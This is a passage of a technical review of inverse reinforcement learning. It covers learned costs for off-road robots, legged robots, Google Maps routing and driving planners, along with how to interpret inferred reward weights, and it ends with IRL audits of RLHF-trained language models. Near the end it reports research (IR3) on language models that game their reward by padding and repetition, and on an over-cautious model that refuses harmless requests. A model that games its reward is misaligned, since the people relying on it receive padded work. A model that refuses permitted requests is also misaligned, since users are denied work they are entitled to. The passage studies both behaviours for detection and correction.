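If road, grass and woods score 0, 1 and 2 on some feature, this formula can give them costs of 1, 10 and 100. A linear cost that matches those values for road and woods has to give grass 50.5, which makes grass about half as costly as woods instead of a tenth.

On greyscale images, the log-linear version reproduced the expert's behaviour in a new region after six rounds. The linear version still took nearly the shortest path after 300 rounds. Both rank cells by a weighted sum of the same features, so the improvement came from the log-linear version's greater range of costs. However, fitting its weights is no longer a convex problem in general.

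With richer features, Ratliff and colleagues got the best results by using linear regression for most rounds and occasionally adding a small decision tree as a new feature. Fully nonlinear regression often overfitted. They remark that the combination produced cost functions resembling those engineers used to write by hand, which were mostly linear with a few special cases.

### Crusher's field trials

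The largest off-road tests used Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle developed with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Crusher planned long routes from aerial and satellite data and adjusted them using its own cameras and lasers. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008), Silver, Bagnell and Stentz reported over 300 kilometres of autonomous driving with learned costs. By the time of their 2010 paper, *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, the total was more than 600 kilometres in officially monitored tests alone.

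Unlike simulated experts, people sometimes demonstrate routes that are not optimal under any positive costs. For example, a person may draw a route across uniform grass that passes a rock at a greater distance than necessary. A tighter route crosses less grass, so its total cost is lower whatever positive cost the grass has. The algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass to reduce the gap, which worsens the fit to other demonstrations. Silver and colleagues scaled the visits of the two paths so that both counted equally. They also compared the planner's path with the lowest-cost path in a narrow corridor around the demonstration, instead of with the demonstration itself. Both changes reduced the loss on new routes, although the corridor made the problem non-convex and a wide corridor removed the benefit.

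On a site of about 60 square kilometres, a team member who had not helped to design the costs drew routes for testing. The average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with an engineered one, Ratliff and colleagues report. Crusher then drove two courses with each map:

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
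| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

The routes from the learned maps were 2 to 3 per cent longer, but their total cost was 15 to 23 per cent lower. The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard system, which engineers had tuned by hand and which had already worked well in the field. The learned maps therefore did better when judged by another hand-made cost function.

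A timed test on a smaller site separates the benefit of learning the weights from the benefit of using more features. Engineers spent 40 minutes labelling terrain for a five-class classifier and 20 minutes choosing a cost for each class. Drawing example routes took 12 minutes.

| Method | Loss on new routes |
|---|---|
| Five classes, costs set by hand | 0.56 |
| Five classes, costs learned | 0.52 |
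| All the original features, costs learned | 0.43 |

Learning five weights from examples worked somewhat better than choosing them by hand. More than two thirds of the total improvement came from giving the algorithm the original features, which were too numerous to weight by hand in the time available.

Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 changes to the structure of Crusher's onboard cost function and over 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimate that this work took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations for the learned version covered about 3 kilometres and took a few hours.

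The onboard costs also had to suit the planner. Crusher's global planner ignores the vehicle's limited ability to turn, while its local planner considers a small set of manoeuvres that the vehicle can perform. Silver and colleagues learned costs for each planner and compared them with the engineered costs in 295 short trials per version:

| Onboard costs | Average speed (m/s) | Safety stops per trial |
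|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, after adapting the demonstrations to its manoeuvres | 3.39 | 0.030 |

The last version drove faster than the engineered one, and their rates of safety stops did not differ statistically significantly. But those rates are based on only about nine and eight stops, so a moderate difference in safety could have gone undetected.

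The costs learned with the global planner were too low to make the local planner avoid obstacles, and the rate of safety stops doubled. The human driving was the same in every case, so the learned costs partly compensate for the planner's limitations and do not only reflect the drivers' opinion of the terrain.

### Margins for paths and footsteps

Even an expert cannot easily plan every footstep for LittleDog, a four-legged robot, as it crosses rocky ground. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, let the expert give advice at two levels. The expert draws a path for the robot's body at the upper level, then looks for a badly placed foot at the lower level and shows where it should have gone.

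Both kinds of advice constrain the same weights. The reward of a stance is a weighted sum of features such as the slope under the feet and the area of the triangle formed by the three supporting feet. The reward of a body position is the average reward of the stances that correspond to it, so it is also linear in w. The QP is to

minimise ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C₁ Σ ξ + C₂ Σ η

subject to

w · φ(demonstrated stance) ≥ w · φ(other stance) + 1 − ξ for every other stance within one step

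w · μ(demonstrated path) ≥ w · μ(other path) + 1 − η for every other path

with one slack ξ per footstep demonstration and one slack η per path demonstration. C₁ and C₂ set the penalties on the two kinds of slack. The footstep constraints compare single stances, so they require no planning. There are too many paths to list, so the algorithm starts without path constraints, solves the QP, plans with the resulting weights and adds a constraint whenever the planned path violates the margin.

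The training data consisted of one path and 20 footsteps on an easy terrain, which took about 10 minutes to collect. The table shows crossing times in seconds:

| Terrain | Both kinds of advice | Footsteps only | Path only | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 31.03 | 33.46 | Fell | 40.25 |
| Harder test terrain | 35.25 | 45.70 | Fell | Fell |

With footstep advice alone, the robot crossed the test terrain by a very roundabout route. Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning controllers by hand, and none of these did significantly better than the learned one. The table gives only one time per condition, so it does not show how much the results vary between runs. Safe footing depended on the planner as well as the learned weights, because the planner rejected footholds the legs could not reach and steps in which a leg would hit an obstacle.

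Ratliff and colleagues also tested their nonlinear methods on legged robots. With LEARCH, LittleDog learned to prefer stable cracks in rocky ground, although the evidence again consists of pictures. With MMPBoost, a simple route planner learned to imitate the body paths found by a slow footstep planner, which served as the expert. The simple planner's costs then guided the footstep planner's search. With a hand-engineered guide, the search examined on average 11 times as many positions for a two-legged robot as it did with the learned costs, and 3.5 times as many for LittleDog, though the ratios varied widely. The weights in this application only have to make the search faster, so it does not matter whether they describe anyone's preferences.

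### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) compared margin and probabilistic methods on a far larger problem. Their MDP has 200 million states, one for each road segment, and its actions are turns between segments. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, surface condition and road type. The demonstrations are anonymised trips by people using Google Maps navigation.

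The main measure is accuracy, the share of trips for which the predicted route exactly matches the traveller's. Because training on the whole world takes a lot of computation, most methods were compared on a smaller set of metropolitan areas. The table gives accuracy for car trips as a percentage. The sparse linear reward gives individual road segments their own weights.

| Method | Linear | Sparse linear | Neural | Neural plus sparse linear |
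|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning or LEARCH | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

For cars, choosing the fastest route scored 40.3 per cent, and adding hand-designed penalties raised this to 42.7. The linear margin method did slightly worse than the hand-designed system for cars but better for two-wheelers, with 46.9 per cent against 44.8.

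The probabilistic methods beat the margin method with every reward. The gap was about three percentage points with the linear reward but less than one with the sparse linear reward. Barnes and colleagues attribute the decline of margin methods to their poor robustness to noise in real data. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network added at most about one point, and nothing for the margin method. Adding weights for individual segments to the linear reward gained about four to six points. These weights can capture something about a road that the listed features miss, but they provide no information about roads not yet on the map.

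Margin methods remain attractive because they need only a fast planner, while maximum entropy must account for all possible routes. Barnes and colleagues' RHIP combines the two by using a probabilistic model for the first H steps away from the demonstrated route and the single best route after that. It becomes maximum margin planning when H = 0 and the margin is included in the reward, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum entropy when H is unlimited.

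Worldwide, RHIP with the combined reward achieved 49.6 per cent accuracy for cars, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-designed system. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. They also report a gain of 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers, but their results table has no worldwide data for these, so that figure probably covers fewer regions.

Google can compute and store the reward of every road segment in advance, then answer each request with an ordinary fast route search. After training, a neural reward is therefore no slower to use than a linear one.

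The demonstrations are weaker evidence about what travellers want, because people using navigation were probably following the app's suggestions much of the time. Their routes therefore partly reflect the reward that the app already used. This should favour the existing system in the comparison, which makes RHIP's gain more impressive, but the learned weights also mix travellers' preferences with earlier design decisions.

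### Learned costs beside fixed safety rules

A recent driving planner keeps the margin but replaces the linear reward with a neural network. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, generate a set of trajectories that the car could physically follow and train a network to estimate their costs from camera images. If C* is the cost of the expert's trajectory and C the cost of a sampled one, the training loss for that pair is

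max(0, C* − C + m)

The margin m grows with the distance between the sampled trajectory and the expert's, and rises sharply if the sampled one hits something or leaves the road. A trajectory that stays close to the expert's but clips a parked car therefore needs a much higher cost. As in maximum margin planning, the designer's view of what is dangerous becomes part of the learned cost. But the method checks only a sample of the possible trajectories.

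Abouelazm and colleagues do not rely on the learned costs alone. A separate source, such as a traffic-rule monitor or a signal from a traffic light, can assign a penalty E between 0 and 1 to any point on a trajectory. The planner then uses

(1 − E) × learned cost + E × maximum cost

so E = 1 overrides the network completely at that point. This allows a new rule to take effect without retraining. It is not necessarily an absolute ban, however, because by default the planner averages costs over a trajectory. If costs range from 0 to 1, a trajectory with nine steps at 0.1 and one forbidden step at 1 has an average of 0.19, and would beat a permitted trajectory with a cost of 0.2 throughout.

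On recorded drives, the planner had a lower collision rate than most planners that predict the expert's trajectory directly. It also did so on a second set of real driving logs, without further training. In these tests, the planner does not control the car, and other drivers cannot react to it.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a stricter separation in a planner that does not learn from demonstrations. A language model adjusts most of the cost weights when the situation changes or a passenger makes a request, but it cannot change the very large penalty that applies whenever the probability of a collision exceeds a set threshold.

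## What the weights explain, compared with neural reward models

A linear reward with named features can be written as a short list of weights. Before a robot uses it, a person can look for a weight with the wrong sign, change one that seems too large, or rerun the optimization with a constraint that forbids a positive weight on collisions. A neural reward model scores every situation but has no comparable list, so checking it means trying many situations.

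A person can also calculate what the weights imply. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) converts a driving reward into the distance per collision at which driving is worth as much as leaving the car parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −200 for a trip that ends in a collision. Driving then scores higher than parking if fewer than one trip in 201 ends in a collision. With trips of 10 kilometres, the break-even rate is about one collision every 2,000 kilometres, which few people would accept.

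This check revealed problems in two papers' rewards that a simpler test had missed. It also works on a neural reward, because it needs only the total rewards of three trips. With a linear reward, the designer can also solve for the weight that would fix the problem. For example, a designer who accepts one collision per million kilometres needs a collision weight of about −100,000.

### Five driving styles

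Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment is a good test of such readings, because they described in words what each driver was trying to do. They published six of the fifteen weights for each style:

| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
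| Right lane, nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

At first glance, the weights make sense. Both nice drivers have negative collision weights, and both drivers who aim for other cars have positive ones. The first driver's lane weights also follow the stated order of preference (right, middle, left, off the road), although the weights for middle and left are almost equal.

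The weights in the last row are harder to believe. This driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars, yet the collision weight is slightly positive. The lane weights are even stranger, because taken at face value they imply that a driver who could not use the middle lane would rather leave the road than move to either neighbouring lane. The demonstrator spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane, so the demonstration gave no evidence about that choice.

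Both oddities come from the way the algorithm works. Its weights point from an average of the policies found so far towards the demonstrator, so each weight shows whether the demonstrator did more or less of something than the algorithm's earlier attempts. The table supports this. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the five differences must cancel, and the position weights in every row do sum to zero, apart from rounding. The weight of −0.510 therefore means the earlier attempts spent a lot of time in the right lane, and −0.011 means they rarely left the road on the left. The positive collision weight probably means only that a driver who never leaves a busy lane hits more cars than those attempts did.

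The nine weights that Abbeel and Ng left out for compactness all concern the distance to the nearest car in the lane. The squares of the six weights in the last row add up to 0.997, which suggests that the full weight vector has length 1. If the first driver's vector also has length 1, the unpublished distance weights account for 99 per cent of its sum of squares, since the squares of the six published weights add up to only 0.009.

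Collision is one of ten distance features. If exactly one of the ten is active at every moment, they are redundant in the same way as the lane features described earlier, and the sign of the collision weight is meaningful only when that weight is compared with the other nine. These readings support Abbeel and Ng's warning that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### How weights mislead

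The driving features all ran from 0 to 1, but a weight's size usually depends on its feature's units. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the range of its feature across the available plans. The product is the most that the feature can change a plan's value.

The penalty determines how correlated features share weight. In the route example, where the expert takes C and both alternatives have a loss of 1, the quadratic program returns weights of 2 for speed and 2 for safety. If the designer enters safety twice, say as "low accident rate" and "good lighting", the program returns 2 for speed and 1 for each copy, so speed looks twice as important as either copy. If the program minimises absolute values instead, every split of the 2 between the copies is equally good, and the solver may give one copy a weight of zero.

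An omitted feature distorts the weights on the others. Suppose the expert's true weights are 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety, but route A also has a toll that lowers its reward by 0.3. A is then worth 0.6 and C is worth 0.75, so the expert takes C. If the toll is missing from the program's features, the program infers that the weight on speed is at most three times the weight on safety, when the true ratio is 9:1. The method's settings also affect the inferred weights. In the earlier example, changing only the designer's loss moved the inferred ratio from 1:2 to 2:1.

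A weight near zero is also ambiguous. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, extend the maximum-entropy model by giving each feature its own level of attention βᵢ:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + … + βₖwₖfₖ)

where fᵢ is the path's total for feature i. The demonstrations depend only on the products βᵢwᵢ, so a product of zero can mean that the person does not care about the feature (wᵢ = 0) or did not attend to it (βᵢ = 0). In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot learns to keep the cup upright and passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

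No analysis of the same demonstrations can resolve this, so in Merker and colleagues' method the robot asks the person for new ones. It first flags features whose totals vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were optimising them, then names those features in its request. The method assigns the new demonstrations different attention levels from the old ones.

### Giving a range instead of a number

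A researcher who publishes inferred weights can also report the smallest and largest feasible value of each weight, using the two linear programs described earlier. The table shows these values for the route example, where the weights add up to 1. Route E, with scores (0.9, 0.5), is available only in the second row.

| What the expert did | Speed weight from the quadratic program | Feasible range | Best of A and B |
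|---|---|---|---|
| Took C | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Unknown |
| Took C although E was open | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.63 | Unknown |
| Took C, then A once C had closed | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.75 | A |

The range shows that 0.50 is still possible, although the first two rows of the second column alone might suggest that the expert cares less about speed than previously thought. The last column matters more to a user because it separates predictions that hold for every feasible reward from those that depend on which reward the program chooses.

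Ranges also reveal correlated features. If safety is entered twice and the weight on speed is fixed at 1, the sum of the two safety weights must lie between 1/3 and 3, but each weight alone can take any value, which shows that only the sum is meaningful. For the middle-lane driver, the useful quantity is the difference between the right-lane weight and the off-road weights. Its range would include both positive and negative values, because a reward that favours the middle lane explains the demonstration regardless of how it ranks the other positions.

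A range can still exclude the true weight, as in the toll example, where the feasible range for speed is 0.25 to 0.75 and the true weight is 0.9. The calculation also assumes that the expert is optimal. If the expert may fall short of optimal by up to 0.05, the range in the first row widens to 0.20 to 0.80.

### Rewards behind language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score highly on it. An auditor who sees only the finished model's answers might use IRL to infer what the training rewarded.

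*Learning from Failures* tests this on language models with 135 to 410 million parameters. The researchers trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then collected 20,000 pairs of answers, each with one from the original model and one from the trained model. The inferred reward must either score the trained model's answer higher by a margin or make that answer more probable in a maximum-entropy model. The *failure-aware* versions apply a stricter requirement to pairs that the current reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. They identify these pairs from the size of the margin alone or with true toxicity labels as well.

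The paper presents the reward as a weighted sum of the coordinates of a text embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. In the experiments, however, a two-layer neural network computes the reward from the embedding, so there are no linear weights to interpret. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates preferred from rejected answers. The last column gives the distance from the true reward after adjusting for shift and scale, and lower is better.

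| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

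The researchers write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but by their own figures the two versions without labels were the furthest from it, even though one of them was the best classifier. They were probably so far off because, without labels, the method also forces a clear gap between answers that the true reward rates almost equally. The paper proves that stricter margins shrink the feasible set. This reduces ambiguity, but the smaller set may no longer contain the true reward.

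An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), did keep the reward linear. The team froze a language model and trained one linear layer on its internal representation of each text. Their loss penalises wrongly ordered pairs twice as heavily, as Ng and Russell's objective did. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred reward classified 84 per cent correctly with a 70-million-parameter model and 89 per cent with a 410-million-parameter one. Retraining the smaller model on the inferred reward reduced its probability of producing toxic text from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, about as much as retraining on the original reward did.

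These tests are easier than a real audit. The researchers knew the hidden objective was toxicity and chose the texts to match, so a high score mainly shows that the representation can separate toxic from harmless language. *Learning from Failures* reports that recovery got worse when fewer pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a harmless one.

Joselowitz and colleagues defend the linear form by arguing that each feature has a clear human meaning, but the features they used are embedding coordinates, which have no names and need not individually correspond to any concept. For example, replacing the two route scores with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, changes the weights from (2, 2) to (2.83, 0). Every route's value and the length of the weight vector stay the same, so the two descriptions are equivalent for a quadratic program. But someone reading the second set of weights would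 think that only one thing matters. An embedding can be rotated in the same way in hundreds of dimensions.

The total score is the part one can interpret. Joselowitz and colleagues edited sentences and found that adding toxic words lowered the reward and removing them raised it. This test is useful, but it works just as well on a neural reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 training rounds. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as a strength because each version might reflect a different human preference. A simpler explanation is that the rewards come from different points in one training run and differ because the data did little to constrain them.

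Part of the ambiguity comes from using comparisons. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the best-fitting reward is generally not unique. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The method also flags unfamiliar prompts where the inferred objective should not be trusted. Inferring a distribution is a probabilistic counterpart to reporting a feasible range.

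### Rewards written as code

A program can express rules that a weighted sum cannot, and people can still read it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write several candidate reward programs in Python from expert and random trajectories. In each round, the method keeps the programs that best separate the two kinds of trajectory and gives the language model examples of states that a program scored badly, to help it revise the code. In some tasks, an agent then trains on the best program, and its behaviour supplies new negative examples.

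On 20 grid-world tasks, GRACE needed only eight expert trajectories per task, while GAIL, a neural imitation method, was given 2,000. When one reward had to serve all the tasks, agents trained on GRACE's reward code succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for GAIL and 95 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Neural rewards did better where the input was a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL with 200 trajectories scored 6,521, while GRACE scored at most 5,921. Sapora and colleagues add that code is poorly suited to raw images.

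One published program rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for correct digits and 100 once the digits match the request. A reader can see from the code that the agent gets the 100 before it has started the timer, which is also noted in a comment. Adding a condition that the timer has started would fix this.

The other program rewards a one-legged hopper. For an input x, it adds 2 × min(0, x), which penalizes negative values by subtracting 2 when x is −1, for example. This line is mislabeled as a bonus for negative values in the comment beside it, so anyone who trusted the comments would misunderstand the reward. The program also subtracts 2 × max(0, x), which makes the total −2|x|. The inputs are numbered, not named, so this part of the program is little more than a list of weights on unnamed features. Yet hoppers trained on GRACE's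 rewards scored about 2,100, close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward.

Readable code can also describe the wrong goal. In a task that required opening two doors in a given order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable counterexample easily corrects such errors, but the counterexample has to come from someone who notices the error or from the agent's own mistakes.

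### Explaining a neural reward afterwards

Another option is to train a neural reward first and break it into readable parts later. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use this approach to look for *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns a high score through shortcuts such as padding its answers. They train a neural reward to pick out the RLHF-trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the original model. The last layer of the network is linear, so the reward is a weighted sum of internal activations. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, turns it into

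reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

The reward is again linear, but its features are learned, so someone has to work out what they mean. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the texts that activated each feature most strongly. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including eight for wordy elaboration and six for repetition.

The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with five known reward models, although the paper's introduction puts them all at 0.89 or above. Beigi and colleagues then penalised the suspicious features in the reward and retrained the language model. This cut an over-cautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent and slightly raised its refusals of harmful ones. The result is direct evidence from a neural model that people can usefully edit an inferred reward.

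The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so the claim that it finds hacking patterns without anyone specifying what to look for is too strong. The features it uses to explain the neural reward also only approximate that reward, which itself only approximates the true one.

| Form of reward | What a person can read | What a person can edit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on named features | Sign and size of each weight | Any weight | Many weights fit, and features may be missing |
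| Weights on embeddings | Scores of example texts | Little, directly | Coordinates have no names |
| Code, as in GRACE | Rules and conditions | Any line | Misleading comments, raw sensor data |
| Neural reward with sparse features, as in IR3 | Machine-written feature labels and their weights | The weight of a feature | Approximate labels, examples of the fault needed |

### Do readable weights help people?

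These comparisons concern what a careful reader could do, and no known user study measures whether people predict or correct behaviour better with inferred linear weights than with a neural reward. The language-model audits scored rewards by computer, and Sapora and colleagues report no tests with people reading the code.

Related work studies how to explain a reward that an agent already has. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they understand the gaps in its knowledge of their reward. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compares a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity.

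Merker and colleagues tested a simpler explanation with 12 people and a real robot arm. Everyone knew the four goals, which were to keep a mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. Each participant gave three new demonstrations in each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task with its current reward, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The score was the true reward of the paths that the learned reward ranked highest, as a fraction of the range across all test paths.

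Naming the feature improved this score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. These differences were statistically significant but small. The robot also always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice. In the main comparison, only the demonstrations that followed an explanation received the special attention levels, so the result reflects the explanation and the weighting together. The study supports giving features names that people understand, but participants never saw any weights, so it does not show that people benefit from seeing them.

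Experiments with ordinary prediction models suggest that being able to read a reward function's weights may not help people spot its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following it when it was right, and transparency made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

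The same design would work for inferred rewards. One group could see a reward's weights and another only examples of the behaviour it produces. Researchers could then close a route, ask both groups where the robot will go, and count how many people in each group notice a weight with the wrong sign.
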